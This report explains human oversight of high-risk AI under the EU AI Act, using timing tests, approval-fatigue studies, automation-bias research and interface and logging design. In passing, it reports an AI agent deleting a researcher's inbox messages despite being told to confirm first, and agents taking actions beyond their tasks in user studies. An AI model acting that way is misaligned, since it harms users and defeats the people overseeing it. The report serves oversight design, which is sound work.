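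These studies concern programming, office work and everyday errands, which are not high-risk in themselves. The exact percentages may not carry over to the uses in Annex III, because an official who decides about real families may take more care than a volunteer with a simulated inbox. The official would still face the same difficulty, because a harmless-looking request can depend on something the agent did ten steps earlier.

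### Three kinds of measure

The draft oversight standard sorts oversight measures into three categories. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards body, lists them in its table of contents as retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Only the table of contents is openly available, so the definitions and detailed requirements may turn out narrower or broader than the names suggest. In their ordinary meaning, the names fit the four systems like this:

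- **Retrospective review** takes place after the outputs. It suits the retrained aid software, because a slow decline in awards shows only across many cases. It comes too late for any harm that happens within minutes.
- **Alert-triggered intervention** lets the overseer do other work until a warning comes. It suits the pump, which could sound an alarm when blood sugar falls. It fails if the pump doesn't know that anything is wrong, for instance because its sensor is faulty.
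- **Continuous monitoring** means that someone watches while the system runs. It could suit an agent that is working on sensitive files. Gaube and colleagues warn that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, so it is hard to keep up for a whole shift.

An organisation can combine these measures. A hospital might rely on alarms day and night and have a specialist review each patient's records once a month.

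The official using the fixed aid software approves every output beforehand, but none of the three names refers to this kind of approval. A later heading on remote biometric identification, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", suggests that review has to come first for those systems, as Article 14(5) will require. For other systems, the table of contents does not make clear whether approval is one of the three kinds of measure or something separate.

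### The timing test

The draft also has a clause headed "Reaction timeframe". Whatever that clause requires, an organisation can already run a simple test of its own. An overseer can prevent harm from a running system only if:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to settle < time to harm*

Timing starts when the system goes wrong. Time to settle is the time between the overseer's action and the end of the danger, and it is easy to forget. For example, stopping an insulin pump does not remove the insulin already in the patient's body.

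The figures below are invented, apart from the agent's decision time, which is the median that Hossain and colleagues measured with their combined statement.

| | Retrained aid software | Insulin pump | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A new version underpays large families | The pump gives too much insulin | The agent deletes a shared folder |
| Time to notice | 7 days, from a weekly report | 5 minutes, from an alarm | 5 seconds |
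| Time to decide | 2 days | 2 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Time to act | 1 day | 1 minute | 2 seconds |
| Time to settle | 4 days, to recalculate awards | 15 minutes, for sugar to work | None |
| Total | 14 days | 23 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Time to harm | 21 days, when payments go out | 40 minutes | 1 second |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Both systems could easily fail this test. If the authority gets its report every 30 days instead of every seven, the total rises to 37 days and families receive the wrong payment. If the patient is asleep and takes half an hour to wake, the pump's total is 48 minutes. An organisation should therefore run the test on the worst case it can reasonably expect, such as a night shift or a holiday week, rather than an average day.

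Oversight of the agent fails because nobody can read and react in a second. Requiring approval beforehand would solve this, because the folder would stay in place until someone agreed to delete it, but it takes up the overseer's time. If the agent asks 200 times in a session and each decision takes 33 seconds, the overseer spends about an hour and fifty minutes answering.

People may go much faster in practice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds an action. The actions were simpler than the unsafe file transfer to the auditor, but eight seconds would leave little time to trace where a file came from.

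### When people are too slow

Another heading in the draft is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters evidently expect some systems to act too fast for people to intervene. An organisation with such a system can set limits in advance, make the system's actions reversible or decide not to use it.

Baum and Laux illustrate limits with a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct the braking as it happens, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand and adjust it after seeing how the car behaves. They regard this as a form of human on the loop, as long as someone can keep revising the limits, and they think it may still work for agents that act too fast to correct. A limit for the pump might be a maximum hourly dose at night, and a limit for the agent might be a spending cap or no access to the shared folder.

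A limit should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. Without permission to delete, the agent could not have done this, even if it misunderstood her.

People also find it hard to decide in advance what to allow. Yan let another 35 people set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond its task, they approved two thirds of them. In a simulation, the software behind such rules also failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

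Limiting what a system can do may achieve more than relying on people to react quickly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The oversight method affected how many problematic actions people faced more than how well they corrected them.

Reversibility helps because it lengthens the time to harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and execution in stages wherever the task permits. If the deleted folder stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, a weekly check is enough for the agent's overseer to pass the timing test. An email to 4,000 applicants cannot go in a recycle bin, but the agent could leave it as a draft. A wrong benefit decision is only partly reversible, because the authority can pay the difference later but a family may have lost its home in the meantime.

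If neither limits nor reversibility can reduce the risk enough, whoever is in command should keep the system away from the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, declined some high-risk tasks. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email. A deployer can likewise list which tasks its own system should decline, which need confirmation and which need a user watching.

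### Should a person approve every action?

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, which means that a person approves every action, but it concedes that the volume of actions often makes this impossible. The Act will require only proportionate oversight.

Baum and Laux argue that good monitoring may protect people better than routine approval, because a person who approves everything without thinking provides no meaningful oversight. They prefer an overseer who is prepared and able to intervene to a sign-off that exists only on paper. AESIA would presumably agree that such a sign-off is inadequate, so the disagreement is mainly about how often approval becomes a formality.

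That seems to happen often with AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The table compares the results of this and the two other experiments from 2026 for people who had to approve every action.

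| Experiment | People | Bad requests | Share of bad requests that people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 14% |

Yan counted any action beyond the assistant's task as bad, including mild ones such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. The commands in Anthropic's test were more dangerous, yet people refused far fewer of them. One likely reason is that bad requests were rare, as in ordinary work, and the testers had got used to saying yes. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

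Anthropic had a product to promote, an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), far more than the testers did. The testers stopped only six commands that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943, a small gain for so many interruptions.

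Yan's results support AESIA's position more. People who approved every action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, where a model let some actions through and referred the rest to a person, people blocked 54%. The group with standing rules blocked about 40%. The model had referred every overreaching action, so people in the second group could have refused them all, but they approved almost half. Showing people fewer requests is evidently not enough to make them refuse the bad ones.

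The best form of oversight seems to depend on the number of decisions and how much each one matters. The aid official receives a few dozen proposals a day, each with reasons, and a mistake can leave a family without money for rent. AESIA's recommendation fits that job well, as long as somebody else looks at the overall pattern of awards. For an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, having a person approve each one is probably worse than combining firm limits, automated checks and a person who intervenes at important points.

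A good time to step in is before the agent starts. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as taste, but they seem to read them. A deployer could require a person to approve the plan and every step that cannot be undone. The overseer could then monitor the rest and regularly review what the automated check has blocked and allowed.

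Experienced users approve fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. An organisation shouldn't leave how closely agents are supervised to each person's habits, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners watched agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. Written rules on which steps need approval would at least stay the same when people are tired or short of time.

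An automated check can support an overseer, but under Article 14 it cannot replace one. Relying on the check alone would also be unwise where a single mistake could be disastrous. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

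## How well people catch AI errors

An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a right one. An aid official might approve an award that the software wrongly based on last year's income, or might distrust the software and cut a correct award. Article 14 warns only about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The opposite tendency, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*, can harm a family just as much.

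Automation bias also has a less obvious form, in which an official relies too much on the software without accepting a bad proposal from it. If the software usually flags missing documents, the official may stop looking for them and then overlook a gap when no flag appears.

### Early research on automation

Psychologists encountered these problems in aircraft and factories decades before officials began getting advice from software. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate, which can be the hardest part of the job.

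Loss of skill was one of Bainbridge's main concerns. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Operators have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge pointed out that later generations would not have that experience.

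Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who rushes in because of an alarm has no time for that.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, but can't follow every calculation as it happens.

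Operators can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

*Ironies of Automation* reports no experiment, but about thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If that is right, telling busy overseers to be more careful will probably achieve little.

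### How a reviewer can add errors

Whether an overseer improves the results depends partly on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the aid software proposes 1,000 awards and gets 200 of them wrong. An official corrects 60% of the wrong awards but also spoils 5% of the right ones. The official therefore fixes 120 errors and adds 40, so the number of wrong awards falls from 200 to 120.

The provider then improves the software until it gets only 20 awards wrong. The same official, working just as well as before, corrects 12 of these but makes 49 correct awards wrong, so the number of wrong awards rises from 20 to 57.

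If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects and *f* the share of right outputs that the overseer spoils, oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With the improved software, the official's review would add more errors than it removed if the official wrongly changed more than about 1.2% of the correct awards. An authority might still want the review if the 12 errors it corrected would have left families homeless and the 49 it introduced were small overpayments. The formula gives every error equal weight, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most.

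### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and people using AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. For the second analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some errors may remain.

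Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| People using AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The first row is encouraging for an authority that wants software to help its officials, but it is little evidence about oversight, where what matters is what the person adds to the AI. In the 2024 analysis, that depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people alone outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI alone outperformed people.

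One of the experiments shows both outcomes. The AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

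In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, just as the aid official does. The results are therefore relevant to Article 14, but they don't show that oversight is useless. Gaube and colleagues set out three goals for oversight, and the most demanding is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. An overseer can also reduce harm by taking over when a system fails, or by catching certain errors. An average score for accuracy or speed might not show that a doctor had caught a single error that would have killed a patient.

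The 2026 analysis also has less evidence on this point than its size suggests, because only 171 of its results came from experiments that tested the AI alone.

### Doctors with AI advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI tool that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

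The counts in the study also make it possible to work out how well the physicians did as overseers of CORA:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

The physicians ended up right in only a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. When CORA was right, they were wrong only 10% of the time, but there were so many of these cases that this still produced 67 errors. If they had accepted every answer, they would have been right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%) rather than 608, but they would also have repeated all of CORA's errors, including the 31 they avoided.

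CORA used Llama-4 Scout in this experiment, a model far from the best available. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. Physicians who review a more accurate model's answers have fewer errors to catch and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three trials with other language models that had similar results. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on patient care, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI helped whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI again did not clearly outperform AI alone.

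Estimates of automation bias in medicine vary widely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI. In a trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of readings, and that the pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in only 0.2%.

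The knee figure is a share of errors, while the lung figures are shares of all readings, including the many in which the AI was right. The lung trial is encouraging because harm was rare and the pathologists improved more often than they got worse. But a hospital cannot infer from the 0.2% figure how often its pathologists would notice when the AI is wrong.

### Hiring and lending

An overseer may also have to notice that a system is unfair, which is hard to tell from a single case. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few hiring studies compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

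*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. They saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

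The applicants were real people who had already done a test. Some of the professionals earned more if the person they hired had added up more numbers in five minutes, and the others earned more if the person they lent to had paid back more money. The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 chose without AI;
- 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality;
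- 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans, though less strongly.

The researchers told the group using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its AI as readily as the other group followed the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. The fair AI removed that bias, while the generic AI led them to favour men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

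Yet the professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with AI advice as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That seems only partly right, because the discriminatory AI still changed whom the professionals chose, even though they often rejected its advice. An authority could therefore find many overrides in its records and still have a discrimination problem.

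The experiment had low stakes, since the professionals earned only about €4 to €6 each for their choices. In real jobs they might take more care, but they would also have an employer to please. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when making such decisions, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

### Why people miss errors

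Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an aid official who has to type a reason for each approval could paste the same sentence every time.

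Rare errors make the problem worse because people come to expect the next output to be right. The testers of Anthropic's coding agent let dangerous commands through more often as a session went on, though tiredness may have contributed. People who oversee a system that seldom fails also get little practice in recognising failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their human operators.

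Time pressure limits how much an overseer can check. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, observed in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. An official with two minutes per family can see whether a proposed award looks normal, but probably can't read the whole file, so they may approve a wrong award because it looks ordinary or reject a correct one because it looks unusual.

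Loss of skill can also cause both kinds of failure. An official who has not calculated an award in five years may no longer know what a family with irregular income should get, and newer colleagues may never have learned. Neither would have a firm basis for accepting or changing the software's proposal.

Overseers also need to find out whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they got no such feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. If nobody tells the aid official which families later appealed successfully, the official may learn very little about the software, even from years of experience.

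The evidence for these causes is uneven. Researchers have tested vigilance directly for decades, but much of the argument about lost skill is based on industrial operators. It is reasonable to expect officials to lose skill too, though those who still read files and talk to families may lose it more slowly.

### What researchers have tried

The 2024 meta-analysis found that **explanations** made no significant difference, although an official who can see the grounds for a proposal should be better able to judge it. In the 2026 analysis, the gain from using AI rather than working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors.

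Some experiments suggest that people do not reliably catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study, explanations made physicians agree with diagnoses more often, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

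This happened because convincing citations made physicians more willing to accept CORA's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and a physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if a citation seemed to support it, but in only 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so other features of the questions may explain part of the difference.

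**Confidence scores** show an overseer the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis either. A score can help only if it is lower when the system is wrong and the overseer looks more closely at outputs with low scores.

**Deciding first** means the official sets an award before seeing the software's proposal. Green regards this as promising in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). It gives the official an independent opinion and leaves a record of any change of mind. But the physicians in the CORA study decided first, and when CORA was wrong, they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. Nobody in that study saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show whether deciding first made this less common. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* included both orders and found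 benefits from each. Deciding first takes time, because the official has to assess every family from scratch.

**Dividing the work** between the person and the AI may be the most promising approach. In most experiments, the AI makes a complete decision and the person makes it again, whereas under a division of labour each does a different part. For example, the aid software might check the arithmetic and the documents while the official assesses whether a family faces hardship. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work this way, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis linked division of labour to better results, even when compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect and call for controlled experiments.

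In a more specific version, the software narrows down the options by calculating a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite research in which this method made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. In a high-risk system, somebody would still have to oversee the cases that the software decided alone.

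Practice addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impossible. Officials could assess a few files a week without the software. Bainbridge advised against making a live system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that training in general has had inconsistent results.

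None of these remedies has reliably made people good at catching AI errors. In particular, giving overseers explanations is weak evidence that oversight will work, even if they find the explanations very helpful.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. His evidence includes people who accept bad advice and judges who override algorithms in harmful ways.

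He also argues that the policies can themselves cause harm. An authority that could not justify letting flawed software decide about benefits can say that the software only advises and that an official checks each case. Requiring this check makes the software look safe even if the official seldom catches an error. When a family loses its home, the authority can blame the official who approved the award, and the people who bought and built the software escape responsibility.

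Elish (2019) had already named this transfer of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after studying several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame. The person thereby protects the technology, as the account on EPIC, a site about ethnography in business, explains.

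*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a crash than participants who had a choice. So overseers may not feel responsible for a decision that others later blame on them. This is unfair, and it is also bad for safety, because people who feel that nothing depends on them have less reason to pay attention.

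Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures the public without any evidence of what the person does. They recommend asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has measured it.

Green wants institutions to take responsibility for choosing to use an algorithm, and to have evidence that people can oversee it before relying on that oversight. He does not conclude that governments should let the software decide alone.

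The AI Act partly addresses this objection, because having a human reviewer does not exempt a provider from the other high-risk rules, and the legal duties fall on organisations. But the Act cannot stop a manager or a newspaper from blaming the official, and it does not require anyone to prove by experiment that overseers catch enough errors.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence against oversight but reply that it can work if the overseer meets four conditions:

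- **Causal power.** The overseer can actually change the outcome. The aid official lacks it if the authority pays the software's amount regardless, or if the stop button is broken.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. An official who never sees a family's current income cannot know that the software used last year's.
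- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. An official who wants to clear the queue by noon, or who dislikes foreign applicants, may have other priorities.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. This helps explain what is wrong with a moral crumple zone. If the official could not change the award or had no way to see that it was wrong, they were not responsible for the error and should not take the blame.

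The conditions also help explain what went wrong in the experiments. More power to override the AI would not have helped either group, since the physicians could already change every answer and the hiring and lending professionals could reject any advice. The physicians had poor epistemic access because of a misleading citation. The professionals knew when the AI was biased, but their own preferences and their loyalty to employers could still interfere with their oversight.

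People have also caught AI errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and drivers who intervened when their autonomous car was heading into danger. The people who identified birds raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90%.

These successes show that people can sometimes oversee AI, but they don't prove that the four conditions are enough. Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions from philosophy, law and psychology and did not test them experimentally. It is also easy to explain any failure afterwards by saying that a condition was missing. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective". Gaube and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote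 in March 2026 that the conditions for effective oversight were not yet understood.

Green's claim that policymakers assume too much has strong support. Across hundreds of results, people who had the final say over a good AI made its results worse on average, and the usual remedies have a poor record. His claim about blame has weaker support, because it relies on argument and on cases such as the accidents Elish describes rather than on measurements of who gets blamed. The four conditions are convincing as a minimum, since it is hard to imagine someone overseeing AI effectively without knowledge or power. It is still not known whether a person who meets all four will catch enough errors.

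Whether officials at the aid authority can improve on the software's awards depends largely on whether they have information it lacks. Officials who talk to families and hear about a job loss before it reaches any database resemble the people who were good at recognising birds. If they see only the same figures as the software and have less time to consider them, they are closer to the people who judged hotel reviews, and their changes could easily make the awards worse.

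## Setting up the overseer's work

How much an official can add to the aid software depends heavily on what the authority arranges before the official starts work on cases. The provider builds the screen and the controls, but AESIA expects the authority, as deployer, to run acceptance tests before relying on them. The authority can use those tests to find out whether its own officials could oversee the software with the screen and controls provided.

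### What the overseer needs to see

Suppose the software proposes €400 a month for the family whose parents have both lost their jobs, because it used last year's income, and the right award is €900. The official is most likely to notice the error if the screen shows four things.

**The system's limits.** An official on the fiftieth case of the day is unlikely to remember the provider's warning about irregular incomes. The warning should appear only beside the cases it concerns, because people stop reading a warning that appears on every case.

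Providers don't always know their own systems' limits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software that runs on another company's general-purpose model. The provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs from that company, and the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system. An authority whose supplier is in this position could ask for test results on families like those that apply to it, which the supplier can produce without knowing how the model works inside.

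The screen should show the source and date of each fact in the case, so that the official can see that the income figure is 14 months old. It should also show what the software did not use, such as a dismissal letter that the family sent yesterday.

**The output and its uncertainty.** A proposal of €400 looks exact, while a range of €350 to €950 suggests that something is unclear. As with the confidence scores in the experiments, a range helps only if it is wider when the software is likely to be wrong. AESIA also recommends showing what would have changed the result. A line such as "with no income since March, the proposal would be €900" would help the official find the mistake. Families should get similar explanations, including the conditions under which the authority would accept a refused application, so officials will need this information when a family phones.

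The case screen should flag anomalies in a single file, such as a missing payslip. For patterns across many files, AESIA wants technical staff to have their own view of the system's performance. Officials should be able to alert these staff from the case screen.

The overseer's screen can also leave out the cases that most need a second look. Punzi and colleagues describe hiring software that scores applicants and draws up a shortlist for recruiters. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist cannot notice that a good applicant is missing from it, so the employer should mix in some applications that the software ranked low.

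### Controls to disregard, override and reverse

The draft oversight standard has a separate clause for each of these three powers, as the table of contents from DIN shows. An authority has reason to keep them apart too, because each has different consequences for the family. (Halting the whole system is another function again.)

| Control | When the official would use it | What has to happen next |
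|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The software has mixed up two families' files | The official assesses the family without a proposal on the screen, and the case stays open until someone decides it |
| Override | The software proposes €400 and the official awards €900 | The payment system pays €900 |
| Reverse | The authority paid €400 last month and has only now found the mistake | The authority pays the missing €500, corrects its letter and tells any other office that relied on the award |

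During acceptance tests, a tester should change an award and follow the change through to the payment. The tester should then wait for the next monthly run, because software that recalculates every award might restore the €400 without notice. Reversal is probably the hardest control to build, because much of what must be undone is in payment systems and letters outside the AI software.

If officials can accept a proposal with one click but must go through six screens to override it, they will accept more proposals when they are tired. Accepting should not be the preselected option, and a button that approves a whole page of cases at once defeats the purpose of reviewing them one by one.

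### The record of each decision

AESIA wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. For the family in the example, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | €400, software version 3.2 |
| Main data behind it | Income from last year's tax return |
| Final award | €900 |
| Control and reason | Override, both parents lost their jobs in March |
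| Official and time | Official 14, opened at 10:02, decided at 10:11 |

If the authority keeps both the software's proposed award and the official's final award, it can work out how often officials change proposals, by how much and for which families. The final award alone wouldn't show whether the official had corrected the software or agreed with it. If half of all overrides involve a recent job loss, the provider knows to fix how the software handles those cases.

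The record should preserve what the screen showed at the time. This helps a family that appeals, and it protects an official who missed a letter because the screen never displayed it. The times at which the official opened and decided the case are weaker evidence, because an official who took nine minutes still may not have read the file. They would, however, prove that an official who decided in four seconds had not read it.

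The log should also record changes to the input. An official who wants to make a higher award but avoid the override form could alter an answer in the application until the software proposes the amount they want. Without a record of that change, the log would show that the official and the software agreed.

### Competence, training and AI literacy

Article 26(2) will require overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not define these words. For the aid official, competence should at least mean being able to work out an award without the software.

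Training should then cover the particular system. AESIA recommends explaining how the provider designed the system to meet the Act's requirements, how to use the monitoring screens, and how the organisation manages risks. It also recommends a final assessment of what people have learned. The authority should pay special attention to training when the provider changes the model or its data, because an official who has learned the weak points of version 3.2 may look for the wrong errors in version 4.

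Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy, which already applies and covers every AI system, not only high-risk ones. The European Union softened this duty in 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what people already know, where they will use the system and whom it affects, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The duty also covers others who operate AI on a provider's or deployer's behalf, so it would include temporary reviewers from an agency.

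According to the amendment's preamble, the change was made because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Council had wanted a purely voluntary arrangement and the European Parliament something more prescriptive, so they compromised. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The change affects overseers less than other staff. An authority could satisfy Article 4 by running a good course, even if one official learned little from it. Once Article 26(2) applies, the authority could not assign that official to oversee the aid software.

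### What authority means in practice

An official who must justify every override to a manager, but never an acceptance, has little authority, even if they formally have the final say. Each override takes extra time and invites questions, so an official who is unsure about a case will learn to accept the software's output.

Officials should still have to justify their overrides. The hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment let their own preferences influence their choices, and a family deserves to know why an official cut its award. But managers should examine acceptances too, so that officials know a careless acceptance can also get them into trouble. A manager with time to read 50 files a month could pick 25 overrides and 25 acceptances and check whether each award fits the evidence.

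The same principle applies to second signatures. An authority might reasonably want two people to approve any award above €2,000, as long as the rule also applies when the official accepts the software's figure. If it applies only when the official changes the figure, it makes overriding the software harder than accepting its result.

Limits built into the screen can also take away an official's authority. If the software lets officials adjust a proposal by no more than 10%, the family in the example can get at most €440, even if the official thinks it should get more. The authority should put the official's powers in writing, including the power to leave the software out of a case, and then check that the screen lets the official use them.

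### How many people the work needs

Even a well-trained official with full authority needs time to read the file. The number of people an authority needs on duty is:

*cases per day × minutes per case ÷ (60 × productive hours per person)*

Suppose the authority receives 1,200 cases a day and a real review takes 6 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 120 hours. If each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day after meetings, breaks and phone calls, the authority needs 20 reviewers.

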